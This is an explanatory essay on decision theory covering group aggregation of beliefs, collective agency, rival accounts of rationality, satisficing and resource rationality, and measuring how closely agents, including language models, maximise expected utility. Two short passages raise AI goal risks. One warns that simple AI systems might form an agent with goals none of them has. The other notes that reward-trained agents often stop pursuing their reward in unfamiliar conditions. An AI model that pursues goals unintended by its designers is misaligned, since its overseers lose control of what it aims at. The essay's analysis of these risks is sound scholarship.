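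"Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes" (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) proposes that a group should have to follow its members' shared preferences only when the members agree on how likely each option is to lead to each result. If they are all indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. This condition does not apply when two men both want to fight a duel because each thinks he is the likely winner. The paper proves that a group satisfies the condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities.

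The condition surprisingly settles how to combine beliefs, even though it covers only cases in which people agree. The proof starts with events that everyone thinks have a probability of one half. Everyone is indifferent between getting the better prize if such an event happens and getting it if it doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too and must also give the event a probability of one half. The proof then uses these events to derive a formula for all the others.

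A group can be misled even when its members agree on a bet's chance of winning. Adapting an example from Mongin and Pivato, suppose a treasure lies in one of three houses in a row. Ann and Ben both start by giving each end house a probability of 49% and the middle house 2%. Ann then learns that the treasure is not in the right-hand house, and Ben learns that it is not in the left-hand one. Each now gives 96% to the end house they have not ruled out. They can take a bet that pays both of them if the treasure is in either end house, or one that pays both if it is in the middle. Both prefer the first and agree that it has a 96% chance of winning, so the condition requires the group to prefer it too. But their combined information rules out both end houses, so the treasure must be in the middle.

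*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the same criticism and adds that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition already knows enough to pool their information. Averaging beliefs may be sensible when people judge the same evidence differently, but if they have different evidence, they should share it first.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a different test. They accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong, but when people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. A unanimous preference should therefore count only if a single set of beliefs would justify it for everyone. This rules out the duel, since each man should fight only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and they cannot both have such a chance. It also rules out letting the weather decide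 who gets the bicycle. It allows the bet on the end houses, because a shared belief that the treasure is probably in one of them would justify the bet for both Ann and Ben.

### When a group behaves as one agent

A group may act like a single agent even if nobody has worked out what it ought to want. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as an agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. Any behaviour maximises a function that gives every result the same number, so they also require a non-trivial agent to change its behaviour when circumstances change.

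One of their examples is a common design for artificial agents with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. Neither part aims at the reward, but together they behave like one agent that maximises it. The paper warns that several simple AI systems might accidentally form an agent with goals that none of them has.

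Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each citizen had their own utility function for their country's pollution and the world total, and the citizens of each country voted on how much it should pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' tastes, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether a model that treated each country as a single agent could predict the new levels of pollution better than a forecast of no change.

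| Voting method | Error, countries as single agents | Error, no change expected |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, a country asks its citizens how much they value each level, picks the level with the highest total, and charges each citizen for any loss that their answer causes the others. Without the charges, citizens could gain by exaggerating their values. The country follows Harsanyi's formula, with equal weights on the values its citizens report, and behaves almost exactly like one agent.

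Median voting picks the middle one of the citizens' favourite pollution levels. It avoids circular group preferences because pollution levels, like sums of money, lie along a line. The country is then nearly as predictable as a single agent, although the method ignores how strongly anyone feels. A group can therefore behave like one agent without giving everyone's utility proper weight.

Under the third method, a citizen drawn at random makes each decision for the whole country. Whoever is drawn has a utility function, but a different citizen may decide next time, and treating the country as an agent predicts its behaviour less accurately than assuming that nothing will change.

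The simulation is deliberately simple and is meant as a proof of concept. Even when voting turns a country into a single agent, the country controls only its own pollution, while its citizens also suffer from other countries' pollution. Solving the model therefore means searching for a Nash equilibrium among the five countries, which are in the same position as Crusoe and Friday.

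## Rival accounts of what "rational" means

Nash used a word with no settled meaning when he wrote that he would have thought Alchian and Williams "more rational". Luce and Raiffa (1957) admitted in *Games and Decisions* that "rational" is "far from precise" and means different things in different theories. They thought it loosely covers any assumption that players maximise something, or that they have complete knowledge of a situation too complex for a real person to take in.

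A player's utility need not match the money or the score, since a poker player may bluff for the thrill of it and an adult may lose to a child on purpose. Luce and Raiffa reported that many people therefore thought the first assumption was empty, and that the only factual question was whether a person has a numerical utility at all. Game theorists also assume that each player knows everyone else's utilities in full. This second assumption has factual content, but it is often plainly false. Luce and Raiffa hoped that such unrealistic assumptions would at least lead to experiments that improved on them.

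Fifty years later Blume and Easley wrote that "no two economists share a common definition", and described five models of rationality then in use. They objected most to the name "rational expectations" for the hypothesis that people's beliefs about the economy match the true probabilities. A person can act in their own interest as they see it while holding inaccurate beliefs. But "rational", like "cruel", both describes and judges, so an economist who calls accurate beliefs rational implies, without arguing for it, that anyone with inaccurate beliefs is at fault.

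### Other people's rationality

Arrow (1986), in *Rationality of Self and Others in an Economic System*, argued that a person's rationality depends on the economy around her. In the most complete theory of competition, every good has a known price today for delivery at every future date and in every contingency. A farmer can sell her wheat now for delivery next spring, or for delivery only if next year's harvest fails. She only has to compare prices to maximise.

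Most of those markets don't exist, so she needs a model that predicts future prices. Arrow considered this a far heavier burden than optimising at known prices. Needing such a model also contradicts a common argument for markets, that prices save people from having to know about the rest of the economy.

Arrow observed that equilibria become much less well defined when markets are missing. Suppose ten farmers each have one load of wheat, which they can sell in autumn for 10 or store until spring at a cost of 1.5. The spring price will be 16 minus the number of loads stored. If four farmers store their wheat, each gets 12 − 1.5 = 10.5, which is more than the autumn price. If a fifth joins them, each gets only 9.5. In equilibrium exactly four farmers store, but they could be any of 210 groups of four. If all ten expect a spring price of 12, all ten will store and the price will be 6.

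Similar problems arise under imperfect competition. A baker in a crowded market needs to know only the going price of bread. The only baker in town has to know how much she would sell at every price she might charge. If a second baker opens, her sales also depend on what he charges.

A defender of the definition can reply that the farmer still maximises expected utility given her beliefs, and that her bad forecast is mistaken rather than irrational. This saves the definition for individuals, but the definition then implies very little about markets. A farmer who expects a price of 20 and a neighbour who expects 5 can both be rational, so economists who want to predict the price have to add an assumption about what people believe.

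### Consistency and the last apple

The most modest account of rationality requires only that a person's choices be consistent with one another. Blume and Easley explain that economists value the discipline this account imposes, because it needs few assumptions about other people's minds and leaves little room for a researcher's own values. Savage said he used his axioms to "police my own decisions for consistency", as one might use logic to find contradictions among one's beliefs. To explain this comparison, Sugden tentatively suggests that a person who makes a decision commits herself to the reasons that determine it, and that two decisions are inconsistent if no single set of reasons could determine both.

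Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that choices, unlike statements, cannot contradict each other on their own, so nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something besides the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

In Sen's example, a dinner guest is offered a basket with one apple left in it. She would like the apple but takes nothing, because it is rude to take the last one. If the basket held two apples, she would take one. She therefore chooses nothing over the apple in the first case and the apple over nothing in the second, which breaks the consistency rule behind Samuelson's programme. Yet her behaviour makes sense. The same two choices would be odd if the guest cared only about eating fruit. An observer can tell the two kinds of guest apart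 only by finding out what they care about. In a later essay, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen (2012) answered yes.

Luce and Raiffa had described similar cases in 1957. In one, a diner offered steak or fish orders the fish. When the waiter mentions that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs, the diner switches to steak. He doesn't trust an ordinary restaurant with a steak, but in his experience only good ones serve snails.

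Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish the diner from the guest. The diner cares about the quality of the cooking, which doesn't depend on the length of the menu, so the menu matters to him only as evidence of that quality. The guest cares about the menu itself, because nobody can state the rule against taking the last apple without mentioning what else is in the basket.

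Expected utility theory can handle cases like the diner's. In another of Sen's examples, a person would accept an invitation to tea from someone she hardly knows, but would stay at home if he offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. Suppose tea in a respectable house has a utility of 10 for her, staying at home 6, and tea in a house where people take cocaine 0. She should accept if she thinks the chance that the house is respectable is more than 60%. The offer of cocaine reduces that chance to zero, so she should stay at home.

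Cases like the guest's are harder. Luce and Raiffa gave another, about an arbitrator who considers how far each side falls short of the most it could have hoped for. If Ann and Ben can have any utilities that add up to 10, he gives them 5 each, so that both fall 5 short. If a new rule then limits Ann to 5, an even split is still possible, but it would give Ann everything she could hope for and leave Ben 5 short. The arbitrator might move to 2.5 for Ann and 7.5 for Ben, so that each falls 2.5 short. Ann may well think this unfair, but he is not confused, even though he has abandoned an option that he chose from a larger set and could still choose.

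Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, respond to Sen by making the norm part of the theory. They represent a norm by listing every pair (*S*, *w*) for which it forbids taking option *w* from the set *S*. A person then chooses rationally if she takes a permitted option that she ranks at least as high as every other permitted option. The guest's norm forbids her only from taking the apple when the basket holds just one. Both of her choices then fit a single ranking, in which the two apples are equally good and either is better than nothing. They also prove which patterns of choice a ranking can explain once the norm is given.

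A theorist has to fix the norm before observing someone's choices. If he could write it afterwards, he could forbid every option the person had turned down, and any behaviour would count as rational. Bossert and Suzumura don't recommend arbitrary norms, but nobody can tell from the choices alone which norm is right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues restore consistency differently, by treating an apple from a basket of one and an apple from a basket of two as different options. They accept that this does not refute Sen's argument, because one has to know what the guest cares about before deciding which options to treat as different.

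### How finely to describe an outcome

A theorist who can redescribe outcomes freely can show that any behaviour maximises utility. If "doing what she actually does at this moment" has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0, even someone who behaves erratically is maximising utility. Sugden makes the same complaint about defining rationality as consistency. Choices are consistent relative to some theory that predicts them, so anyone who behaves as the theory predicts counts as rational. Defining rationality as utility maximisation therefore requires a limit on what counts as an outcome, which should exclude such tricks without excluding things that people really care about.

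Regret is a good test of rival accounts of what "rational" means. Suppose Cathy can choose between two of three bets, with prizes in pounds, on the colour of a ball that is equally likely to be red, white or blue.

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Second bet | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Third bet | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Each bet pays £20 on average. Suppose Cathy compares her winnings with what the other bet would have paid, and that missing out on £20 upsets her more than twice as much as missing out on £10. In a choice between the first two bets, she will miss out on £10 if she takes the first and the ball is red or white, and on £20 if she takes the second and the ball is blue. She therefore prefers the first. By the same reasoning, she prefers the second bet to the third, and the third to the first.

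Sugden helped develop a theory of regret that allows such cycles. On Hume's view, regret is a passion, and feeling it is not unreasonable. Cathy's cycle, like Jack's, disappears if "the first bet, having turned down the second" and "the first bet, having turned down the third" count as different options.

But Savage's theory rules out that description, just as it ruled out disappointment at one's bad luck, because it lets a theorist attach any result to any state, which Broome calls the "rectangular field assumption". The theory also requires a preference between any two acts, which Savage explained as what the person would choose if they were her only options. Nobody could offer Cathy a choice between having turned down the second bet and having turned down the third. Sugden concludes that the theory leaves out something Cathy cares about, and so cannot justify transitivity as a necessary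 part of rationality.

Broome treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference between them. Under this test, regret may count as a difference, but Cathy's "doing what she actually does" does not. Broome also accepts preferences between things that nobody could choose between, and interprets them as judgements about which would be better. Cathy can judge whether it would be worse to have missed £20 than £10, even if she never faces a choice between them. This saves transitivity, but it gives up Savage's aim of basing everything on choice. Someone who wants to check whether Cathy is rational has to ask her what she thinks is good, and may have to dispute her answer.

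### Sound methods of deciding

Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, objected instead that economists judged whether an act was the best one and ignored how anybody could find it. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he suggested using "rational" only with an adverb. A decision is objectively rational if it actually achieves the most, subjectively rational if it achieves the most given what the person knows, and deliberately rational if the person consciously set out to fit means to ends. He thought that people fall far short of objective rationality because they think of only a few of their options and foresee only some of the consequences.

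In a 1955 article, Simon described a simpler way to choose, which he soon called "satisficing". The person sets a standard for what is good enough, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it.

Selling a house was one of his examples. Suppose a seller receives one offer a week, equally likely to be anything from £200,000 to £300,000. Each week on the market costs her £2,000, and an offer lapses if she doesn't accept it at once. The table shows, in thousands of pounds, how she does on average if she accepts the first offer at or above a given minimum.

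| Minimum | Weeks on the market | Price | Price after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (any offer) | 1 | 250 | 248 |
| 250 | 2 | 275 | 271 |
| 280 | 5 | 290 | 280 |
| 290 | 10 | 295 | 275 |

The best minimum offer to accept is 280. With an offer of 280 in hand, the average gain from waiting for one more offer is (300 − 280)²/200 = 2, which equals the cost of waiting another week.

A satisficer doesn't need to know any of this. She might begin with a minimum of 270 because a neighbour got that much, raise it if good offers come quickly, and lower it after a few bad weeks. If she sticks to 270, she will average 278.3 after costs, only 1.7 less than the best rule would give her.

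Many economists answer that satisficing is maximising with the cost of search included, since under the best rule in the table the seller also takes the first offer that is good enough. George Stigler analysed shoppers' search for low prices this way in 1961. If they are right, Simon discovered an overlooked cost rather than a new kind of rationality.

But the seller can work out 280 only if she knows the range of offers and how likely each one is, and can do the calculation. Finding these things out also takes time or money. Suppose a valuer would tell her the range for a fee of 1 thousand. To decide whether to pay, she has to estimate how much his advice would improve her minimum, which depends on how likely she thinks each possible range is. She could spend time improving that estimate as well, but first she would have to decide how much time to spend. Every optimisation seems to require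 another to decide how much effort to put into it. The economist Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that, under certain conditions, a theorist can add all these levels to the original problem and still describe the person as choosing the best option, though this doesn't give the seller a way to do the calculation.

Satisficing avoids the regress because the seller doesn't claim that her minimum is the best one. But she may then choose a very bad one, which is the weakness of Simon's account. A seller who accepts any offer at all is satisficing too, and gives up 32 thousand on average. In 1976 Simon called behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, but he still needed a way to tell which deliberation is appropriate. The obvious test is whether a method gives good results for someone with limited time and knowledge, which means comparing methods by how much utility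 they produce.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues made this test precise in the 1990s. If *L*(*M*) is the set of programs that a machine *M* can run, the best program is

*l*\* = the *l* in *L*(*M*) with the highest expected utility when *M* runs it.

This takes account of the time spent calculating, because a program that calculates for too long acts too late. It also avoids a regress, because a designer or natural selection can find the best program, so the program itself doesn't have to. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people, and call a mental shortcut "resource-rational" if it makes the best use of a limited brain. The house seller cannot apply this standard herself, because finding the best program for her own brain would be far harder than selling a house, but somebody else can use it to judge or design a method of deciding.

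### What survives reflection

Gilboa, who developed the worst-case theory of Ellsberg's urn with Schmeidler, lets people judge their own behaviour. He calls a way of behaving irrational for someone if an analysis of it would embarrass her. The analysis can include logic and theorems but no new facts, so a gambler is not irrational just because he wishes he had backed the winning horse.

Gilboa's definition is useful in practice because it separates choices that teaching might correct from those that will persist. Savage changed his answer to Allais's problem when he saw it set out as a table of tickets, so by this definition his first answer was irrational for him. The students who read the arguments of both Allais and Savage and kept their answers were rational by the same definition, provided they understood what they had read. Teaching will not remove choices like theirs, so economists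 who want to predict what people do must allow for them.

On Gilboa's account, the same choice can be rational for one person and irrational for another. A vain person who can't follow the analysis will never be embarrassed, while a nervous one may be embarrassed by any fluent lecturer. Gilboa accepts this. He wants "irrational" to mean that someone has failed by her own standards, rather than that she disagrees with theorists.

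In 2010 Gilboa, Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Schmeidler distinguished two standards, using two of Simon's adverbs in new senses. A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right. It is subjectively rational if others can't convince her that it is wrong. Let *C* be the set of probability distributions that the evidence allows. Their theory ranks an act *f* at least as high as an act *g*

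objectively, if *f* has at least as much expected utility as *g* under every distribution in *C*;

subjectively, if the lowest expected utility of *f* over *C* is at least as high as the lowest for *g*.

With Ellsberg's urn, anyone can be convinced that betting on "black or yellow" is better than betting on red, but nobody can prove that betting on black is better or worse than betting on red. Someone who still has to choose between black and red bets on red under the second rule, which is the worst-case theory again.

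The paper proves that the two rankings use the same set *C* if the person meets two conditions. Her subjective ranking must agree with the objective ranking wherever the latter exists. She must also prefer a certain result to an uncertain act unless she can prove that the act is at least as good. The first condition is hard to reject, but the second only requires caution. Someone who treats black and yellow as equally likely, and is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, can't be convinced that she is wrong either.

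Sen describes rationality as a broader kind of reflection, in which people subject their choices "to reasoned scrutiny" (quoted in DesRoches and Wells, *Pluralism about rationality in economics*). They examine their objectives, values and priorities as well as their actions. Hume denied that reason could examine ultimate ends in this way. On Sen's account, a perfectly consistent miser might still have reason to question his goals. But the account has no formal rules and does not determine which act a person should choose.

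DesRoches and Wells see a close relation between Sen's account and Immanuel Kant's idea of autonomy. Kant held that reason alone can give a person a motive, and that some principles bind her whatever she wants. Sugden explains that such a principle must be one she could will every rational agent to follow. A version of this test favours Rose and Bill swapping caps, since neither would want everybody to follow the rule "keep your cap". Sugden adds that a person could will that rule without logical inconsistency, so the test gives this result only if it also takes account of what people want. The result also depends on how the rule is described. Rose might be happy for everyone to follow the rule "keep your cap if you are Rose", and anyone using the test has to explain why that rule does not count.

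### Guiding, judging and explaining

Philosophers disagree about what kind of reason expected utility theory describes. Hampton, in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, contrasts two answers. Gauthier and others hold that reason's only role is to serve a person's ends, and that the theory describes how it does so. Savage's view suggests that the theory describes the form of good reasoning, as logic does, without reference to ends. Hampton also reads von Neumann and Morgenstern as offering only a tool for prediction. That reading seems too narrow, since they wanted a solution to include instructions for each participant.

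Both answers have problems. If reason only serves a person's ends, it is hard to see how wanting a guaranteed minimum could be irrational, as many people do want one in Allais's problem. Yet the independence axiom restricts what she may want as well as how she gets it. If the theory is formal, whether choices conflict should depend only on their form, and Sen's example of the guest shows that it doesn't.

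In *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued that people expect decision theory to do three jobs: guide people making decisions, provide a standard for judging those decisions, and explain and predict what people do. He concluded that no single interpretation of the theory can do all three, because each job requires a different understanding of utility and of outcomes.

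The questionnaire that described one weekend in Paris in two ways shows the conflict over outcomes. A psychologist explaining the inconsistent answers has to treat the two descriptions as two options, because the respondents saw them that way. But a critic can only call the answers a mistake if both descriptions count as the same option.

Utility raises a similar conflict. If the shipyard owner's utilities just record her choices, they can only extend the answers she has already given. If they measure how good each result would be for her, they can guide her. But then the representation theorems do not show that she should maximise their average, because those theorems are about utilities derived from preferences.

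Pluralists accept that the concept of rationality serves several purposes and want a separate concept for each. DesRoches and Wells argue that social scientists develop an idea of rationality to answer a particular question and then mistake it for the meaning of the word. They compare this to calling a paintbrush a failure because it is bad at hammering nails. They sort theories of rationality by whether these describe what goes on in a person's mind or only her behaviour, apply to individuals or groups, and are meant to explain or predict.

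DesRoches and Wells give the example of the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1962 that a market can respond rationally to prices even if the people in it are irrational. Suppose shoppers with £12 each divide it between bread and cheese at random, and so spend £6 on cheese on average. If cheese costs £2 a piece, they buy an average of three pieces. If the price rises to £3, they buy an average of two. Demand falls as the textbook predicts, although nobody has maximised anything. An economist who only wants to know how sales respond to the price can describe these shoppers as maximisers, but a psychologist who wants to know how they decide cannot. Similarly, DesRoches and Wells think supporters of bounded rationality are asking economists to study how people make decisions, rather than offering a rival to the economists' theory.

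Pluralism ends some pointless quarrels, but it makes theories harder to test. If an experiment contradicts a theory, the theory's defenders can always say that the experimenters asked the wrong question. Pluralism also offers little help when different concepts recommend different acts. Irene and Rachael each want to know whether to drink the toxin, and neither can follow two concepts if one recommends drinking it and the other recommends leaving it alone.

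Binmore defends the standard theory by demanding consistency only in what Savage called small worlds, such as a chess problem or a casino. In a small world, people can think in advance about everything that might happen and correct their inconsistencies before they act. In a large world, something unforeseen may always turn up, so people have to deal with some things as they happen. Savage compared these two approaches using the proverbs "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it".

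### Expected utility as a stated standard

One can also use expected utility to judge decisions without claiming that it defines rationality. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) does this for people, institutions and language models. It shows how anyone who has adopted the standard can measure how closely an agent meets it.

The usual alternative is to compare an agent's decisions with a list of correct answers or with how things turned out. But experts may disagree about the right answers, and a good decision can turn out badly. Helzner instead supposes that an agent faced with options whose expected utilities are *η*₁, …, *η*ₙ chooses option *i* with probability

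exp(*αη*ᵢ) / [exp(*αη*₁) + … + exp(*αη*ₙ)].

The number *α* measures how sensitive the agent is to expected utility. If *α* is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as *α* grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options worth 0.7 and 0.5, an agent chooses the better one 73% of the time if *α* is 5 and 98% of the time if *α* is 20. If the options are worth 0.7 and 0.69, even an agent with an *α* of 20 chooses the better one only 55% of the time. Small mistakes therefore count for less than large ones, whereas a test that only checks whether an agent ever breaks an axiom treats them alike. Utility has no natural unit, so the researcher has to fix its scale before interpreting *α*.

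Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two language models from 2024 that have long since been overtaken. The models sorted insurance claims and chose between bets on urns like Ellsberg's, while Helzner varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The data supported a pattern in how *α* changed with temperature in only two of the four combinations of model and task. Helzner presents this as an illustration of the method and does not rank the two models by rationality. In computer simulations, the method recovered *α* well but gave little information about an agent's beliefs and utilities separately. It also cannot test whether a model avoids unknown odds, because it assumes that every agent has a single set of probabilities.

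Whether maximising is a good model of artificial agents is a separate question. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives two reasons to think it might be. Competition may eliminate agents that lose money through circular preferences, and developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward. However, an agent trained on a reward often does not pursue that reward afterwards, especially in unfamiliar conditions, which weakens the second reason. Levine also raises Simon's objection that real agents cannot do the calculations that maximising requires. An agent with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps would have to compare 10²⁰ sequences of actions.

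Levine sets out an alternative from neuroscience, in which an agent is a predictor with limited powers of calculation. Its beliefs come from a restricted family that is easy to work with, and it adopts whichever of them best fits what it observes. Its goal is a probability distribution *g* over observations, which gives a high probability to what it wants to observe. The agent picks the plan with the lowest value of

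the average of −log *g*(*x*) over the observations *x* it expects − the information it expects to gain.

Suppose an agent's goal assigns a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. Without a coat, it expects to be warm half the time, and the first term is 1.20. With a coat, it expects to be warm 95% of the time, and the first term falls to 0.22. The agent therefore puts on the coat unless it would learn much more without one.

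If log *g*(*x*) is the utility of an observation, minimising the first term is the same as maximising expected utility. The two models then differ in the second term. A maximiser values information only for the better decisions it makes possible, while the predictor values it directly. Valuing information directly takes less calculation than working out how it will be useful.

Observers of an artificial agent have the same difficulty as those who watched Sen's guest. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that do well under many changes to their surroundings. If researchers know such an agent's utility function, they can work out what causal beliefs it must in effect hold. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments and cares only about cures. One treatment cures 60% of all patients, and the other works only for people who carry a certain gene. If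 the agent switches to the second treatment when more than three-quarters of patients are carriers, it is acting as if that treatment cures 80% of them, since three-quarters of 80% is 60%. But researchers who don't know what the agent wants can't draw this conclusion. It might believe that the second treatment cures every carrier, but consider its side effects as bad as losing 15 cures in every 100 patients.
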